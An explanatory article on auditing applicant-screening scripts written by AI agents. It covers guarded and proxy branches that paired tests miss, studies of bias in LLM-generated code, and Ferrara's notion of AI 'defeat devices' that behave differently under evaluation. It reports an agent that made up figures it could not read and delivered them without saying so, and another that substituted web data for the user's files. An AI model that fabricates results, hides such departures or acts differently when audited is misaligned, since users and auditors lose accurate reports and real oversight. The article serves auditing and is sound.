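# Screening code that behaves differently under audit than on real data

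## Screening scripts written by AI agents and how paired tests audit them

A screening script is a program that accepts, rejects, scores or ranks people based on their records. Employers use them to shortlist applicants, lenders to sort borrowers, and universities to sort students. Until recently a programmer had to write these scripts, but now an AI agent (a language model that can open files and run commands on a computer) can write one from a request in ordinary English.

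Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that the EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, a supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

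A language model can screen applicants directly by reading their résumés and giving its opinion. Gao and colleagues audited 14 models used this way, each of which answered "yes" or "no" to applicants for 24,024 paired job postings. When an agent writes a script instead, it sets the rules once, in the code, which then decides every case. The same file normally gets the same score each time, and anyone with access to the code can look up why, but one bad line affects every file that reaches it.

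### From a request to a shortlist

Suppose a recruiter gives an agent a folder of 10,000 applications and types "shortlist these applicants". The agent opens a few files to see what they look like. It then writes a program that parses each application, which means extracting facts such as years of experience, qualifications and dates, and turns those facts into a score. If the program stops at a file it cannot handle, the agent adds code for that kind of file and runs it again. The recruiter receives a ranked list, perhaps with a paragraph of explanation, but the agent itself has read very few of the applications.

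AI agents habitually write programs, even for tasks that people would do by hand. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared 48 human workers with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents used programs at a rate of 93.8%, including for slides and logos, which the human workers made by hand on screen. Using a program makes sense for a large folder, since it can process ten thousand entries faster than a person and with fewer mistakes.

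The same study gives reasons to doubt that anyone will trace the list back to the files. One agent, asked to copy figures from images of bills, could not read them, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another struggled to extract numbers from company reports the user had supplied and searched the web for reports instead. Wang and colleagues also built a tool that reconstructs an agent's steps from its activity, but it often missed such departures because the reconstructed step merely restated the user's instruction. Checking also takes time. People who handed a whole task to an AI tool worked 17.7% more slowly than people who used none, partly because they had to review and debug the result. These were 2025 agents doing general office work, and newer ones may well read images better, but a recruiter who receives a tidy list still has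 little reason to open the code.

### Branches, guards and protected attributes

A *branch* is a part of a program that runs only when a condition is met, and the *guard* is that condition. A *protected attribute* is a trait, such as race, sex or age, that should not affect the decision. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, give a small example in which all three meet. They asked a language model for a function that selects people suitable for journalism, and it produced logic of this form:

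```
if gender is not "transgender" and major is "journalism":
    accept
otherwise:
    reject
```

To catch this, the testing program creates several people who are identical except for gender, runs the function on each and compares the answers. The function rejects the transgender journalism graduate but not the others. Such a set of made-up records, usually a pair, is called a *synthetic swap*. By this kind of test, up to 60.58% of one model's runnable programs were biased.

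The example also shows that a paired test can miss bias if it uses too narrow a set of records. The benchmark allows two degree subjects, journalism and communication, and the function returns "reject" for communication graduates of any gender. A tester who used only communication graduates would see every comparison match and would not detect the biased condition.

### Where paired tests come from

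Social scientists devised paired tests to detect discrimination by human employers. *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (Riach and Rich, 2002) traces the method to Britain in the 1960s, when W. W. Daniel sent matched pairs of actors to apply for jobs and housing. Critics objected that no two people behave identically in an interview, and that testers who know a study's purpose may unintentionally skew the results toward finding discrimination. In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke avoided both problems by sending matched pairs of written applications. Employers might have noticed identical letters, so the researchers used different letter styles and alternated them between the two groups.

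In the best-known study of this type, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés. About one in 10 résumés with White-sounding names got a callback, compared with about one in 15 with African-American-sounding names. The names were assigned at random, so the gap can be attributed to them. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, a much larger experiment, used more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

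Paired tests appeal to people who audit software in large part because they isolate one cause. Testing a script can also take far fewer pairs than testing human employers, who are so inconsistent that economists need thousands of applications before they can trust a gap. If a script scores the same file the same way every time, a single pair with different scores is enough to show that the changed detail affected the result.

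Paired tests are also attractive for their low cost. Yashwant and colleagues have language models write the résumés. Their demonstration uses 100 base candidates for 5 jobs. Each candidate has a neutral version and nine variants, each signaling one characteristic, such as sex, age, disability or place of residence. They fix the qualifications before adding the signal, because a model that wrote both together might accidentally make one version look more qualified. Bertrand and Mullainathan instead altered the résumés of actual job seekers, which kept the structure of real documents. This difference matters when auditing code because the variety in the test records determines which branches run.

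### Testing without a correct answer

Ordinary software testing compares a program's output with the right answer, but nobody knows the right score for a job applicant. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a general way to test programs when the right answer is unknown. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, a tester cannot easily confirm that the path is the shortest, but if every link can be travelled both ways, the distance from X to Y must equal the distance from Y to X. If the program returns two different distances, it has a fault, even though the tester does not know the true distance.

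*Metamorphic testing* applies that idea to any change whose effect on the output the tester knows in advance. In fairness work the expected effect is usually none. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, define a program as causally fair with respect to a trait if changing that trait never alters the output, for any input. In symbols, where *x* is the rest of the record and *a* and *a′* are two values of the trait:

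*f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *a′*) for every *x*, *a* and *a′*.

The words "for every *x*" are the demanding part. An auditor checks the equation only for the records in the test set.

Chen and colleagues advise treating a passed test as the starting point for further tests, assuming that the program still contains errors. They give the example of a search program with a wrong number in one line. When it searches for 25 in a sorted list of seven numbers, it runs the faulty line but still returns the correct position. Searches for the neighbouring values, 18 and 40, fail and expose the mistake.

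*Differential testing* compares two versions of a program, or one program under two settings, on the same inputs. *Differential Testing of a Verification Framework for Compiler Optimizations* (2022) credits the technique to McKeeman and gives the example of compilers, which translate source code into a form a machine can run. Engineers run a compiler with its optimisations on and then off, and look for any difference in behaviour. More often they compare a new version of a program with an older one because, according to *N-Version Assessment and Enhancement of Generative AI* (2024), versions that are more than copies of each other are hard to find. An auditor of a screening script could ask an agent for a second script, run all the applications through both, and examine those on which the scripts disagree. A disagreement would not show which script was right, and the comparison would miss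 any fault that both scripts shared.

Paired tests also miss a problem unrelated to branches, because a script that rejects everybody passes all of them. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, add pairs in which one candidate has strictly more of the relevant qualifications, so that a screener must respond to relevant differences as well as ignore irrelevant ones. They tested language models that judge résumés directly, but the same addition would suit tests of a script.

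### The accountant script

Suppose an agent has written a script to shortlist accountants from 10,000 files, and the script contains three branches that nobody asked for.

```
for each file in the folder:                      # 10,000 files
    text = read_text(file)

    if text is empty:                             # Branch A: 500 files (5%)
        years_of_experience = 0
        reject, and go on to the next file

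    score = points for experience and qualifications

    if the file format has a nationality field:   # Branch B: 300 files (3%)
        if nationality is not on the list:
            score = score - 10

    if graduation_year is before 1990:            # Branch C: 400 files (4%)
        score = score - 10

shortlist = the applicants with the highest scores
```

Branch A runs on scanned documents. A scan is an image, so the script finds no text in it, records zero years of experience for an accountant who has twenty, and rejects the application. Branch B runs on one file format, which has a labelled field for nationality, and deducts points from applicants whose nationality is not on a list in the code. Branch C deducts points from anyone who graduated before 1990. The example assumes for simplicity that no file meets more than one of the guards, so the branches run on 1,200 files in total,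 or 12%.

The auditor prepares 200 pairs of résumés, and the two résumés in each pair differ only in the name. All the résumés are plain text, give graduation dates from 2010 to 2020 and have no nationality field. The script gives both résumés in every pair the same score.

The audit correctly shows that the script does not use the applicant's name on readable résumés with recent dates. But each of the 400 test résumés fails all three guards, so the audit has not run branches A, B or C, and another 2,000 pairs of the same kind would not run them either. At best, the result applies to the 8,800 files that do not reach those branches. A comparable gap appears when language models judge résumés themselves. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias in simple tests but differences of up to 12% in interview rates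 once they added realistic details about the employer.

### Guarded bias and proxy branches

More varied résumés are nearly all the auditor needs to expose branch B. This branch is a *guarded bias*, meaning that it treats the two members of a pair differently only when its guard holds. The scores differ by 10 points if the auditor uses the correct format and gives one member a nationality on the list and the other a nationality missing from it. Swapping only the names in the correct format reveals no difference, because the branch reads the nationality box and both members have the same entry in it. A nationality swap in plain text also fails to expose the bias because the guard is false.

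Branches A and C are *proxy branches*. A proxy branch ignores the protected attribute, but its guard is true more often for one group than for another. If the auditor turns both résumés in a pair into scans, branch A runs on both, both get zero years of experience and are rejected, and the pair matches. If the auditor gives both a graduation date of 1985, branch C takes 10 points from each and the pair matches again. No name swap can expose either branch, however many pairs the auditor runs, because neither branch reads the name. A script uses only what its code extracts, unlike an employer or a language model, which reads the whole page and may infer race or sex from a name.

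Counting rejections by group reveals the harm. Suppose the 10,000 applicants belong to two ethnic groups of 5,000 each, and 350 of the 500 scans come from one of them. Branch A then rejects 7% of that group and 3% of the other, even though it would treat any two scans alike. It is easier to see that branch C disadvantages older applicants, because a person who graduated at 22 in 1989 is about 59 in 2026.

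An auditor who recognizes graduation date as a sign of age can catch branch C with a pair of résumés, one with a degree dated 1988 and the other 1992. This swap, unlike the one in the audit, works because the guard is true for only one of the two résumés. The same method is less useful for branch A. A text version and a scan of the same résumé will get different results, which proves that the script mishandles scans but doesn't show whether any group sends more of them.

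Galhotra and colleagues similarly distinguish causal discrimination, which a swap detects, from group discrimination, which is a difference between groups in the share that get a favourable result. In their example of group discrimination, loan software considers only income and savings. If older customers have more of both, it approves a larger share of them without ever reading their age. Galhotra and colleagues also cite the software Amazon used in 2016 to choose areas for free same-day delivery, which left out minority neighbourhoods although it did not explicitly consider race.

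However, comparing outcomes across groups cannot replace swap tests. In another of their examples, a bank lends to a random 30% of one racial group and to the 30% of the other group with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but the bank is treating applicants differently by race. An auditor therefore needs both measurements. A survey also called *Fairness Testing* (2022) finds both in use, with swap tests classed as metamorphic relations and group comparisons as statistical measurements.

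Not every proxy branch is unfair. A guard that checks for an accounting certificate may also hold more often for one group, but few people would object to it in a search for accountants. Someone has to judge whether each guard is relevant to the job. Branch A is hard to justify on that basis, because the applicant's experience is on the résumé and the program failed to read it. To justify Branch C, someone would have to explain why an accountant with a degree from 1989 would be worse than one with a degree from 1991. The auditor has to look at the real applications to find out how many people each branch affects and which groups they belong to. The synthetic résumés can't supply those numbers, because the auditor chose their formats and dates.

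## Measured bias in code written by language models

Several research groups have asked language models to write functions that judge people, and counted how many depend on a protected attribute. The published rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the task, the attribute and what counts as biased. The earliest study was *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (2023). Rabbi and colleagues point out that its prompts used loaded function names such as "find_disgusting_people", which few programmers would type. Later studies use neutral requests that are closer to what a recruiter or lender would write.

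### Running the code on matched people

Rabbi and colleagues, whose journalism example appears in the previous section, built *SocialBias-Bench*, a set of 343 programming tasks covering social benefits, university admissions, employee development, health programmes, licences, hobbies and occupations. Each task lists the fields that describe a person, with the values each field can take, and requires a function that decides whether the person qualifies. Some fields, such as degree subject, are relevant to the decision. Others are protected attributes: race, age, gender, religion, marital status, education and employment status.

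*Solar*, the testing program that exposed the bias in the journalism function, runs synthetic swaps for each protected attribute and marks a function as biased if any answers differ. The *Code Bias Score* is the percentage of working programs that Solar marks in this way:

Code Bias Score = (biased programs ÷ programs that run) × 100

The researchers generated five programs per task, or 1,715 for each model. The table shows the overall scores and the scores for four of the seven dimensions, as percentages.

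| Model | Overall | Employment status | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.58 | 33.24 | 31.25 | 20.93 | 19.42 |
| codechat-bison | 40.06 | 10.44 | 21.81 | 14.69 | 10.44 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.33 | 22.74 | 14.69 | 5.25 | 4.31 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.34 | 17.49 | 10.50 | 10.90 | 7.81 |

The paper appeared in 2026, but all four models it tests date from early 2024 or before, probably because it extends *Bias Unveiled* (2024), the group's first paper on Solar.

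The overall score also mixes more and less serious conditions, because it counts education and employment status as protected attributes. Far more employers would defend requiring a degree than considering an applicant's race. Even for race alone, the rates range from about 4% to 19%.

A model's bias score can also change with its settings. Rabbi and colleagues varied the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. When they lowered it from 1.0 to 0.2, CodeLlama's score rose from 28.50% to 65.19%, while codechat-bison's fell from 40.06% to 19.36%. The models also differed in which groups they favoured. In conditions about race, GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to favour Black people, codechat-bison White people and CodeLlama Asian people. An auditor therefore can't assume that a script will disadvantage the group that human employers usually disadvantage.

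### Asking for fairer code

General requests for fairness often made the code more biased. When Rabbi and colleagues told the models to think step by step and consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness, GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias score rose from 60.58% to 72.65%, and codechat-bison's from 40.06% to 55.51%. When the prompt also described the model as a fair and impartial developer, Claude 3 Haiku's score rose from 36.33% to 48.78%. Only CodeLlama improved, by about three percentage points. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning brings out stereotypes the model has learned, but they did not examine the reasoning to confirm this.

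Naming the protected attribute in the prompt seems to work much better. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) asked GPT-4o for functions that assess credit risk, predict income or predict reoffending. In one version of the prompt, they explained what a protected attribute is and named one, such as sex. None of the resulting functions met their definition of bias, for any of the nine combinations of task and attribute. The model tended to leave the named attribute out of the function.

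Rabbi and colleagues designed the *Fairness Monitor Agent*, a group of language-model agents that work alongside the one writing the code. Before any code exists, one agent reads the task, lists the attributes that the decision requires, and treats all others as forbidden. Afterward, a second agent looks for conditions in the code that use a forbidden attribute or omit a required one, and a third rewrites the program to fix them. The review and repair can run up to three times.

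With GPT-3.5 Turbo in every role, the Code Bias Score fell from 48.40% to 27.99% after one round and to 16.91% after three, a relative reduction of 65.1%. The agents never saw Solar's tests, so they could not adjust the code until it passed them. However, the result comes from one old model and a single program per task. It also depends on a task description precise enough to show which attributes matter, and a request such as "Shortlist these applicants" gives an agent much less of that information.

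### The condition that survived repair

Bias on employment status fell only from 22.16% to 16.62% during the repairs, while every other dimension ended at 3.5% or lower. The overall score was 16.91%, so nearly all the programs that were still biased were biased on employment status.

Rabbi and colleagues attribute this to *implicit demographic conditioning*, in which a program treats a group differently because of an association that seems natural from general knowledge of the world. In one of their two descriptions, the program infers employment status from other facts without mentioning it. In the other, employment status appears in the code beside a rule about income, and the reviewing agent accepts it because jobs and incomes are related.

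The second description fits the measurement better. Solar changes only the employment field, so the answer can change only if the function reads that field. The condition was therefore visible in the code, and the reviewer let it pass. GPT-3.5 Turbo both wrote and reviewed the code, and Rabbi and colleagues think the same world knowledge led it to write the condition and then overlook it. Anyone who asks a model to review its own script runs this risk.

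A function that inferred employment status from something else, such as gaps between jobs, would contain a proxy branch, and Solar would report no bias. Rabbi and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out proxies. It also leaves out bias that appears only when two protected attributes change together.

### Reading the program instead of running it

Another weakness of executed tests is that they may never reach the biased line, as the accountant script illustrated. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (2023) reports that its executed tests had a precision of 100%, meaning that every program they flagged was biased. Precision does not measure how many biased programs the tests missed.

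Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, inspected the program text for this reason. They took their tasks and scoring method from *FairCoder*, a benchmark by Du, Huang and colleagues (2025). A FairCoder task shows the model a finished function that starts a score at zero and adds or subtracts points for relevant qualities. It then asks for a similar function for a particular occupation, university subject or medical treatment. The list of available fields mixes relevant qualities with protected attributes in shuffled order.

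The FairCoder scorer works on a syntax tree, a representation of a program's structure built from its text. It searches the tree for conditions that mention a protected attribute, ignoring comments and places where the program only declares the field. If a condition changes the score, the scorer records how many points each group gains or loses, with zero for any group the code doesn't mention. A program that adds one point for men gives men 1 and women 0. Sun and colleagues classify a program as biased if there is any difference between groups. Du and colleagues found that the scorer was 96% accurate when they compared it with human annotators.

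Unlike synthetic swaps, this method could find the nationality rule in branch B of the accountant script without a file in the right format, as long as someone had listed nationality as a protected attribute. It would miss branches A and C, which penalise scans and old graduation dates, because neither reads a protected attribute. Sun and colleagues accept that the scorer misses proxies, and they describe their rates as conservative.

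The scorer is also suited to the FairCoder tasks, in which functions add and subtract points. It could miss the rules in an agent's script, which might reject applicants outright or take points from a separate table. Even when it detects a rule, it cannot measure how many real records the rule affects, so a nationality penalty that applies to three applicants counts the same as one that applies to everybody.

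### Whether reasoning helps

Sun and colleagues used the scorer to test whether models write fairer code when they reason first. They ran nine small open models, including versions of Llama, CodeLlama, DeepSeek and Qwen, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On average, the share of biased programs fell from 0.64 without reasoning to 0.40 with it. Medical tasks had the highest share in both conditions, at 0.81 and 0.54, and hiring tasks had the lowest, at 0.42 and 0.25.

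Much of the improvement comes from three models: CodeLlama 7B, Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 32B. For the other six, the average bias rate fell only from 0.60 to 0.52, and Qwen3 8B became slightly more biased. The same three models had the largest drops in code quality, measured with a tool that checks programs for errors and poor style. Llama 2 13B's bias rate fell from 0.80 to 0.18, but its quality score fell from 0.80 to 0.27.

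These two changes may be related, because the scorer counts a program with no recognisable scoring rule as unbiased, so a broken or unfinished program can look fair. Sun and colleagues instead suggest that quality fell because reasoning shifted the models' attention from writing good code to thinking about demographics. Solar avoids the ambiguity by excluding programs that don't run.

Sun and colleagues' findings seem to contradict those of Rabbi and colleagues, who found that step-by-step reasoning mostly increased bias. But the two studies used different models, tasks and scoring, and Sun and colleagues did not mention fairness in their prompts. We can't reliably predict from these studies how reasoning will affect bias in a particular model's code.

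Fair-sounding reasoning does not guarantee fair code either. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a model had to evaluate applicants to a training programme for computer teachers. Its reasoning warned against disadvantaging certain groups, and it then wrote a rule of this form:

```
if gender is "male" or race is "minority" or "underrepresented":
    score = score + 1
```

Sun and colleagues found many such mismatches by asking GPT-5.1 to label each piece of reasoning as biased or unbiased. In 216 cases they checked by hand, its labels matched the human ones about 82% of the time, so some of the apparent mismatches are probably labelling errors. The teacher example does not depend on those labels, because the warning and the rule can both be read directly. An auditor who read only the agent's explanation of its script would have missed the rule.

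### Testing on existing records

Chen, Tang and Storer came closer to real use by running the generated functions on existing data about people. The credit data covered 1,000 borrowers, the income data 26,904 people from a census, and the reoffending data 2,539 criminal defendants. For each person, they changed one protected attribute to every other possible value and checked whether the function's decision changed. They generated 100 functions for each setting.

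When the prompt required GPT-4o to use every available attribute, 62% of its credit functions were biased on sex. When it could choose the attributes, the figure fell to 21%, compared with 32% for Google's Gemini. When GPT-4o could choose the attributes for its income functions, 78% were biased on sex, 99% on age, and none on race.

Chen, Tang and Storer call a function biased only if changing the attribute alters the decision for more than 10% of people. The 0% rate above therefore means that no function crossed this threshold, though some may still have used race to decide a smaller number of cases.

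The threshold would hide a rule like branch B. If an auditor changed the nationality in all 10,000 applications for the accountancy job, at most 300 decisions (3%) could change, because only 300 files have the format that activates the branch. The script would therefore count as unbiased even though it penalises people for their nationality.

Chen, Tang and Storer based their threshold on the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to spot possible discrimination. Under the rule, it is a warning sign if one group's acceptance rate is less than 80% of another's. The researchers took the 20% gap as an upper limit and chose 10%, reasoning that effects of a few per cent are often noise. They acknowledge that no theory fixes the exact number. The argument about noise is weak here because they asked for functions that always give the same answer to the same input. If such a function changes its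 decision when only the applicant's sex changes, it will do so every time.

### What short lists of attributes leave out

All of these studies simplify the records that real screening scripts handle. SocialBias-Bench divides age into four bands, and FairCoder uses young, middle-aged and elderly. Chen, Tang and Storer started with exact ages but sorted them into bands before testing. The functions receive their input in labelled fields, and the benchmark tasks involve no scanned pages, foreign date formats or files that crash the program.

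The three unwanted branches in the accountant script depend on details of this kind. Nothing prompts a model to write a branch for empty text if the task includes no document. It cannot set a cut-off at a 1990 graduation date if the task has only age bands. Checking whether a file has a nationality field is pointless when every person in the task has every field. The benchmarks do allow simple guards, such as the one in the journalism function, but the Code Bias Score counts that function once, just as it would if the gender rule applied to everybody.

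Short lists of attributes may also exaggerate how often models write openly biased conditions. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) varied the number of other attributes a model could choose from when predicting crime rates. Llama 3.3 70B used protected attributes in its conditions 90% of the time when it had five alternatives and 20% of the time when it had 90. This result comes from one data set, but real applications often contain many details, so the rates from short lists may not carry over to them.

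The rate stayed high when Bui and colleagues asked for code that trains a statistical model on past data instead of code with hand-written conditions. Llama 3.3 70B included protected attributes 95% of the time with five alternative attributes and 93% with 90. Across ten models and seven data sets, protected attributes appeared in about 88% of these programs, compared with about 59% of those with hand-written conditions. The models were selective. Llama 3.3 70B kept 89.1% of the protected attributes but only 11.0% of irrelevant ones, such as a person's favourite colour.

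An agent that has records of past hiring decisions might well train a statistical model on them. Its code would contain a list of fields but no rule such as "subtract 10 points". Bui and colleagues note that including a protected attribute does not prove that the trained model will discriminate, since that depends on the data. An auditor would have to examine the trained model as well as the code that produced it.

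Tests can also miss bias when a language model invents the test records. Du and colleagues asked models to write test cases for functions that assess traits or conditions, and found more bias in the test cases than in the functions. When the models had to describe someone at high risk of HIV, they often described a Black man. If test records follow stereotypes, some combinations of characteristics will be rare or missing, and the tests may never run the branches that apply to those combinations.

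### How far the rates apply to current models

None of these rates describes the frontier models of late 2026. The most recent model in these counts of biased code is GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025 that Bui and colleagues included in their main comparison. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on the separate question of whether code quality depends on who asks for it. Newer models may write fewer biased conditions, particularly if they recognise protected attributes without a reminder, but these studies cannot confirm it.

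There is strong evidence that the tested models often wrote conditions on protected attributes, even when nothing in the request called for them. Researchers found these conditions in code from several model families, both by running the code and by reading it. No one has measured how often a biased condition sits behind a guard that a paired test would miss. To estimate that, researchers would have to give agents folders of varied, untidy files and examine every branch in the scripts the agents write.

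## What counts as behaving differently under audit

To count the biased conditions that a paired test would miss, researchers first need a definition of which scripts to include. The definition has to compare how a script behaves in the audit with how it behaves on real applications.

### Comparing pairs in the audit and in production

Let *f* be the script, *x* a record and *x′* its swapped twin, which is the same record with a protected attribute, or a signal of it, changed. Then define

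*v*(*x*) = 1 if *f* treats *x* and *x′* differently, and 0 if it treats them alike.

The average of *v* over a set of records is the share of them for which the swap changes the result. Call this average *V*(audit) on the audit distribution and *V*(production) on production data. A guarded bias is *audit-dependent* when

*V*(audit) ≈ 0 and *V*(production) > *t*,

where *t* is a tolerance that the auditor states in advance.

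Branch B of the accountant script deducts 10 points for some nationalities, but only in files with a labelled nationality field. If the auditor swaps each nationality on the script's list for one that isn't on it, and vice versa, the score changes in all 300 files that have the field and in no others, so *V*(production) is 300 ÷ 10,000, or 3%. *V*(audit) is zero because none of the test résumés has the field.

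For any bias that sits entirely behind a guard, the average is a product:

*V* = (share of records on which the guard holds) × (share of those on which the swap changes the result).

In branch B, the second factor is 100% wherever the guard holds. The whole difference between audit and production comes from the first factor, which is 0% in audit and 3% in production.

The tolerance is how many affected people the auditor is prepared to overlook. A 1% threshold would catch branch B, but the 10% threshold that Chen, Tang and Storer chose would not. Reporting both factors is safer, because "3% of files, all of them affected" is harder to dismiss than an average of 3%.

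The auditor also has to decide what counts as different treatment. If *v* compares scores, it is 1 for all 300 files. If it compares whether applicants make the shortlist, it is 1 only for those near the cut-off, for whom 10 points decide the outcome. Comparing scores is more useful for finding the branch, while comparing shortlist outcomes is more useful for measuring the harm.

Finally, a script can read its surroundings, such as the folder it runs in, as well as the record. *V*(audit) must therefore come from running the script in the audit, and *V*(production) from running it in production.

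### Comparing groups when the pairs match

For a proxy branch, *v* is zero on every record, so the auditor needs a second measure, *G*, which is the gap between two groups' selection rates. A proxy branch is audit-dependent when *G* is near zero on the audit distribution and above a stated tolerance on production data.

A paired audit practically guarantees the near-zero result because each test résumé appears once for each group, with only the name changed. A script that ignores names must select the same share of both groups, even if the auditor adds scans and old graduation dates. *G* is informative only when the groups' records differ as real ones do.

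Even on production data, *G* can be small for a harmful branch. Branch A by itself rejects 350 scans from one group of 5,000 applicants and 150 from the other, leaving 4,650 and 4,850 readable applications. If the groups are equally qualified and the recruiter shortlists 1,000 people, the groups receive about 489 and 511 places. Their selection rates are 9.8% and 10.2%, and the lower rate is 96% of the higher one, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. Yet 500 people had no chance, and 350 of them came from one group. The gap is small because the script turns down most applicants anyway, so an auditor should also compare how often the branch itself rejects people in each group.

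Legitimate requirements can also widen *G*. An auditor can isolate a branch's effect by running the script on the same applications with and without the branch and measuring the change in *G*.

### Ferrara's definition of a defeat device

In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, Ferrara (2026) borrows the term "defeat device" from vehicle-emissions law to describe AI systems that do better in an evaluation than in use. His definition has three parts, all present in the Volkswagen emissions case. Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the engine software in *How They Did It* and found that it detected a standard emissions test from signals such as time and distance travelled. This detection is the *discriminator*. When the signals did not match a test, the software disabled some of the emission controls, which is the *swap*. The *gap* is the difference in pollution. Outside the test, some cars emitted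 up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Ferrara turns the three parts into conditions on a model, an evaluation with a stated pass criterion, and some measurable property of the input, π:

- Discriminator: π occurs at different rates in the evaluation and in use.
- Concealed swap: the model's outputs differ systematically depending on whether π holds, and neither the model nor its operators have declared π as a trigger.
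- Favourable gap: the model does better on the stated criterion in the evaluation than in use, by at least some amount Δ > 0.

The conditions do not include intent. Ferrara treats whether somebody built the device or it emerged in training as a separate question.

Branch B meets all three conditions. The property is the nationality field, which appears in none of the test résumés and 3% of the real ones. Nobody has declared the penalty. If passing requires both members of a nationality pair to get the same score, the script passes for 100% of the audit records and 97% of the real ones.

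Branch A fails the third condition because a scan and its twin always get the same result. Ferrara separates an evaluation's stated criterion from its intended purpose. Branch A meets the stated criterion, since every pair matches, but defeats the audit's purpose of revealing whether the script disadvantages anyone. But his formula measures the gap only on the stated criterion, so a proxy branch can count as a defeat device only if the audit's pass criterion already includes a comparison between groups.

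### Accidental differences between test and use

Ferrara excludes what he calls incidental distribution shift, in which a model simply performs worse on unfamiliar inputs. He excludes it because no property of the input triggers the change in behaviour. That reason does not apply to a branch in a script, because every branch has a guard, and the guard is such a property.

Looking for faults that have no written guard would not help either. A programmer could remove the "if" from branch A and let the script count the years of experience in whatever text it finds. It would find none in a scan, and the same 500 applicants would drop to the bottom of the list. An exclusion that covered only one of the two versions would depend on programming style. Ferrara's formula does not support this distinction, because "the text is empty" is a measurable property in both versions.

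Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, noticed a related weakness in emissions law, which prohibits mechanisms that simply turn the cleaning system off. A manufacturer could get round the law with software that changes the car's behaviour gradually but drastically. Similarly, a script that deducts half a point for each year since graduation has no cut-off date, but it deducts 15 points more from someone who graduated in 1986 than from someone who graduated in 2016.

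Ferrara's own examples also make the exclusion hard to apply. He counts a model as having a defeat device if its training data contained the benchmark questions, so that it answers those questions better than new ones. Such a model need not detect that it is being tested. It performs better on familiar inputs than on others, which is close to the case he excludes.

The exclusion makes more sense if it depends on how well the property identifies a test. Contag and colleagues also found a timer-based defeat device in the Fiat 500X. The emission controls run for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine starts, which is about as long as many emissions tests. The timer separates tests from long drives quite well, even though it doesn't detect the test itself.

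The guard in branch B is very poor at separating test résumés from real applications. All the test résumés lack a nationality field, but so do 97% of the real applications, so the field's absence is only 1.03 times as common in the audit as in production. The guards in branches A and C are nearly as weak, with ratios of 1.05 and 1.04. A check for a folder that only auditors use would separate test résumés from real applications perfectly.

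On this reading, none of the three branches in the accountant script is a defeat device, a term that is more useful when kept for guards that identify a test. The branches are differences between test and use that more varied audit records would expose. They may still be audit-dependent and harmful, and an auditor should investigate them whether or not they are deliberate. A weak guard does not prove that a branch is accidental, because someone could deliberately write a penalty that reaches only 3% of applicants.

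### Whether an unread line is concealed

Anyone with access to the accountant script could read the nationality rule, but perhaps nobody has. The rule is still concealed under Ferrara's definition because nobody declared it. His example of a declared trigger is a model that refuses a harmful request and states that the request looks like a safety test.

The car cases also show that a mechanism can be documented without being declared to the people who need to know. Contag and colleagues worked partly from *function sheets*, documents copyrighted by Bosch, which made the engine computers. These sheets describe each unit of the software in precise diagrams, and they covered all the code the researchers analysed. They are not generally public, although many circulate among enthusiasts who modify their cars. Even a mechanism's name may reveal little. *10 years of Dieselgate*, a conference talk,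 refers to a well-known defeat device as the "Acoustic Function".

A practical rule for scripts is to call a guard declared if the auditor receives a plain statement of its condition and effect before the audit starts. A comment in the code is enough only if reading the code is part of the audit. A note such as "format-specific adjustments applied" is not enough, because no reader could tell from it that the script deducts 10 points for some nationalities. "Undeclared" is a better word than "concealed", which suggests that somebody meant to hide the guard. If the agent leaves the guard out of its summary and the recruiter never opens the file, the guard stays undeclared even though nobody decided to keep it secret.

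A declared rule can still be unfair. If the recruiter published the nationality penalty, the penalty would no longer meet Ferrara's definition, but applicants would still lose the 10 points.

The older legal definition avoids this problem because it doesn't require concealment. The US rule for motorcycles, *Defeat devices, prohibition* in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers any design element that senses temperature, speed or another parameter to adjust the emission controls and makes them less effective in normal urban use. It exempts a design element if the official test substantially includes those conditions, if the element protects the vehicle against damage or accident, or if it does no more than starting and warming up the engine require.

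The first two exceptions have equivalents for a screening script. If the branch ran on the audit records, the audit result covers it. If the branch serves a purpose that the job requires, the recruiter can defend it. A branch that meets neither condition needs attention, whether or not anyone declared it.

### Software doping and robust cleanness

Computer scientists worked on this problem after the Volkswagen case under the name *software doping*. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) starts by informally defining software as doped if its manufacturer has included hidden functionality that intentionally favours some party against the interests of the user or society. Its simplest example is a printer that rejects a compatible ink cartridge from another company.

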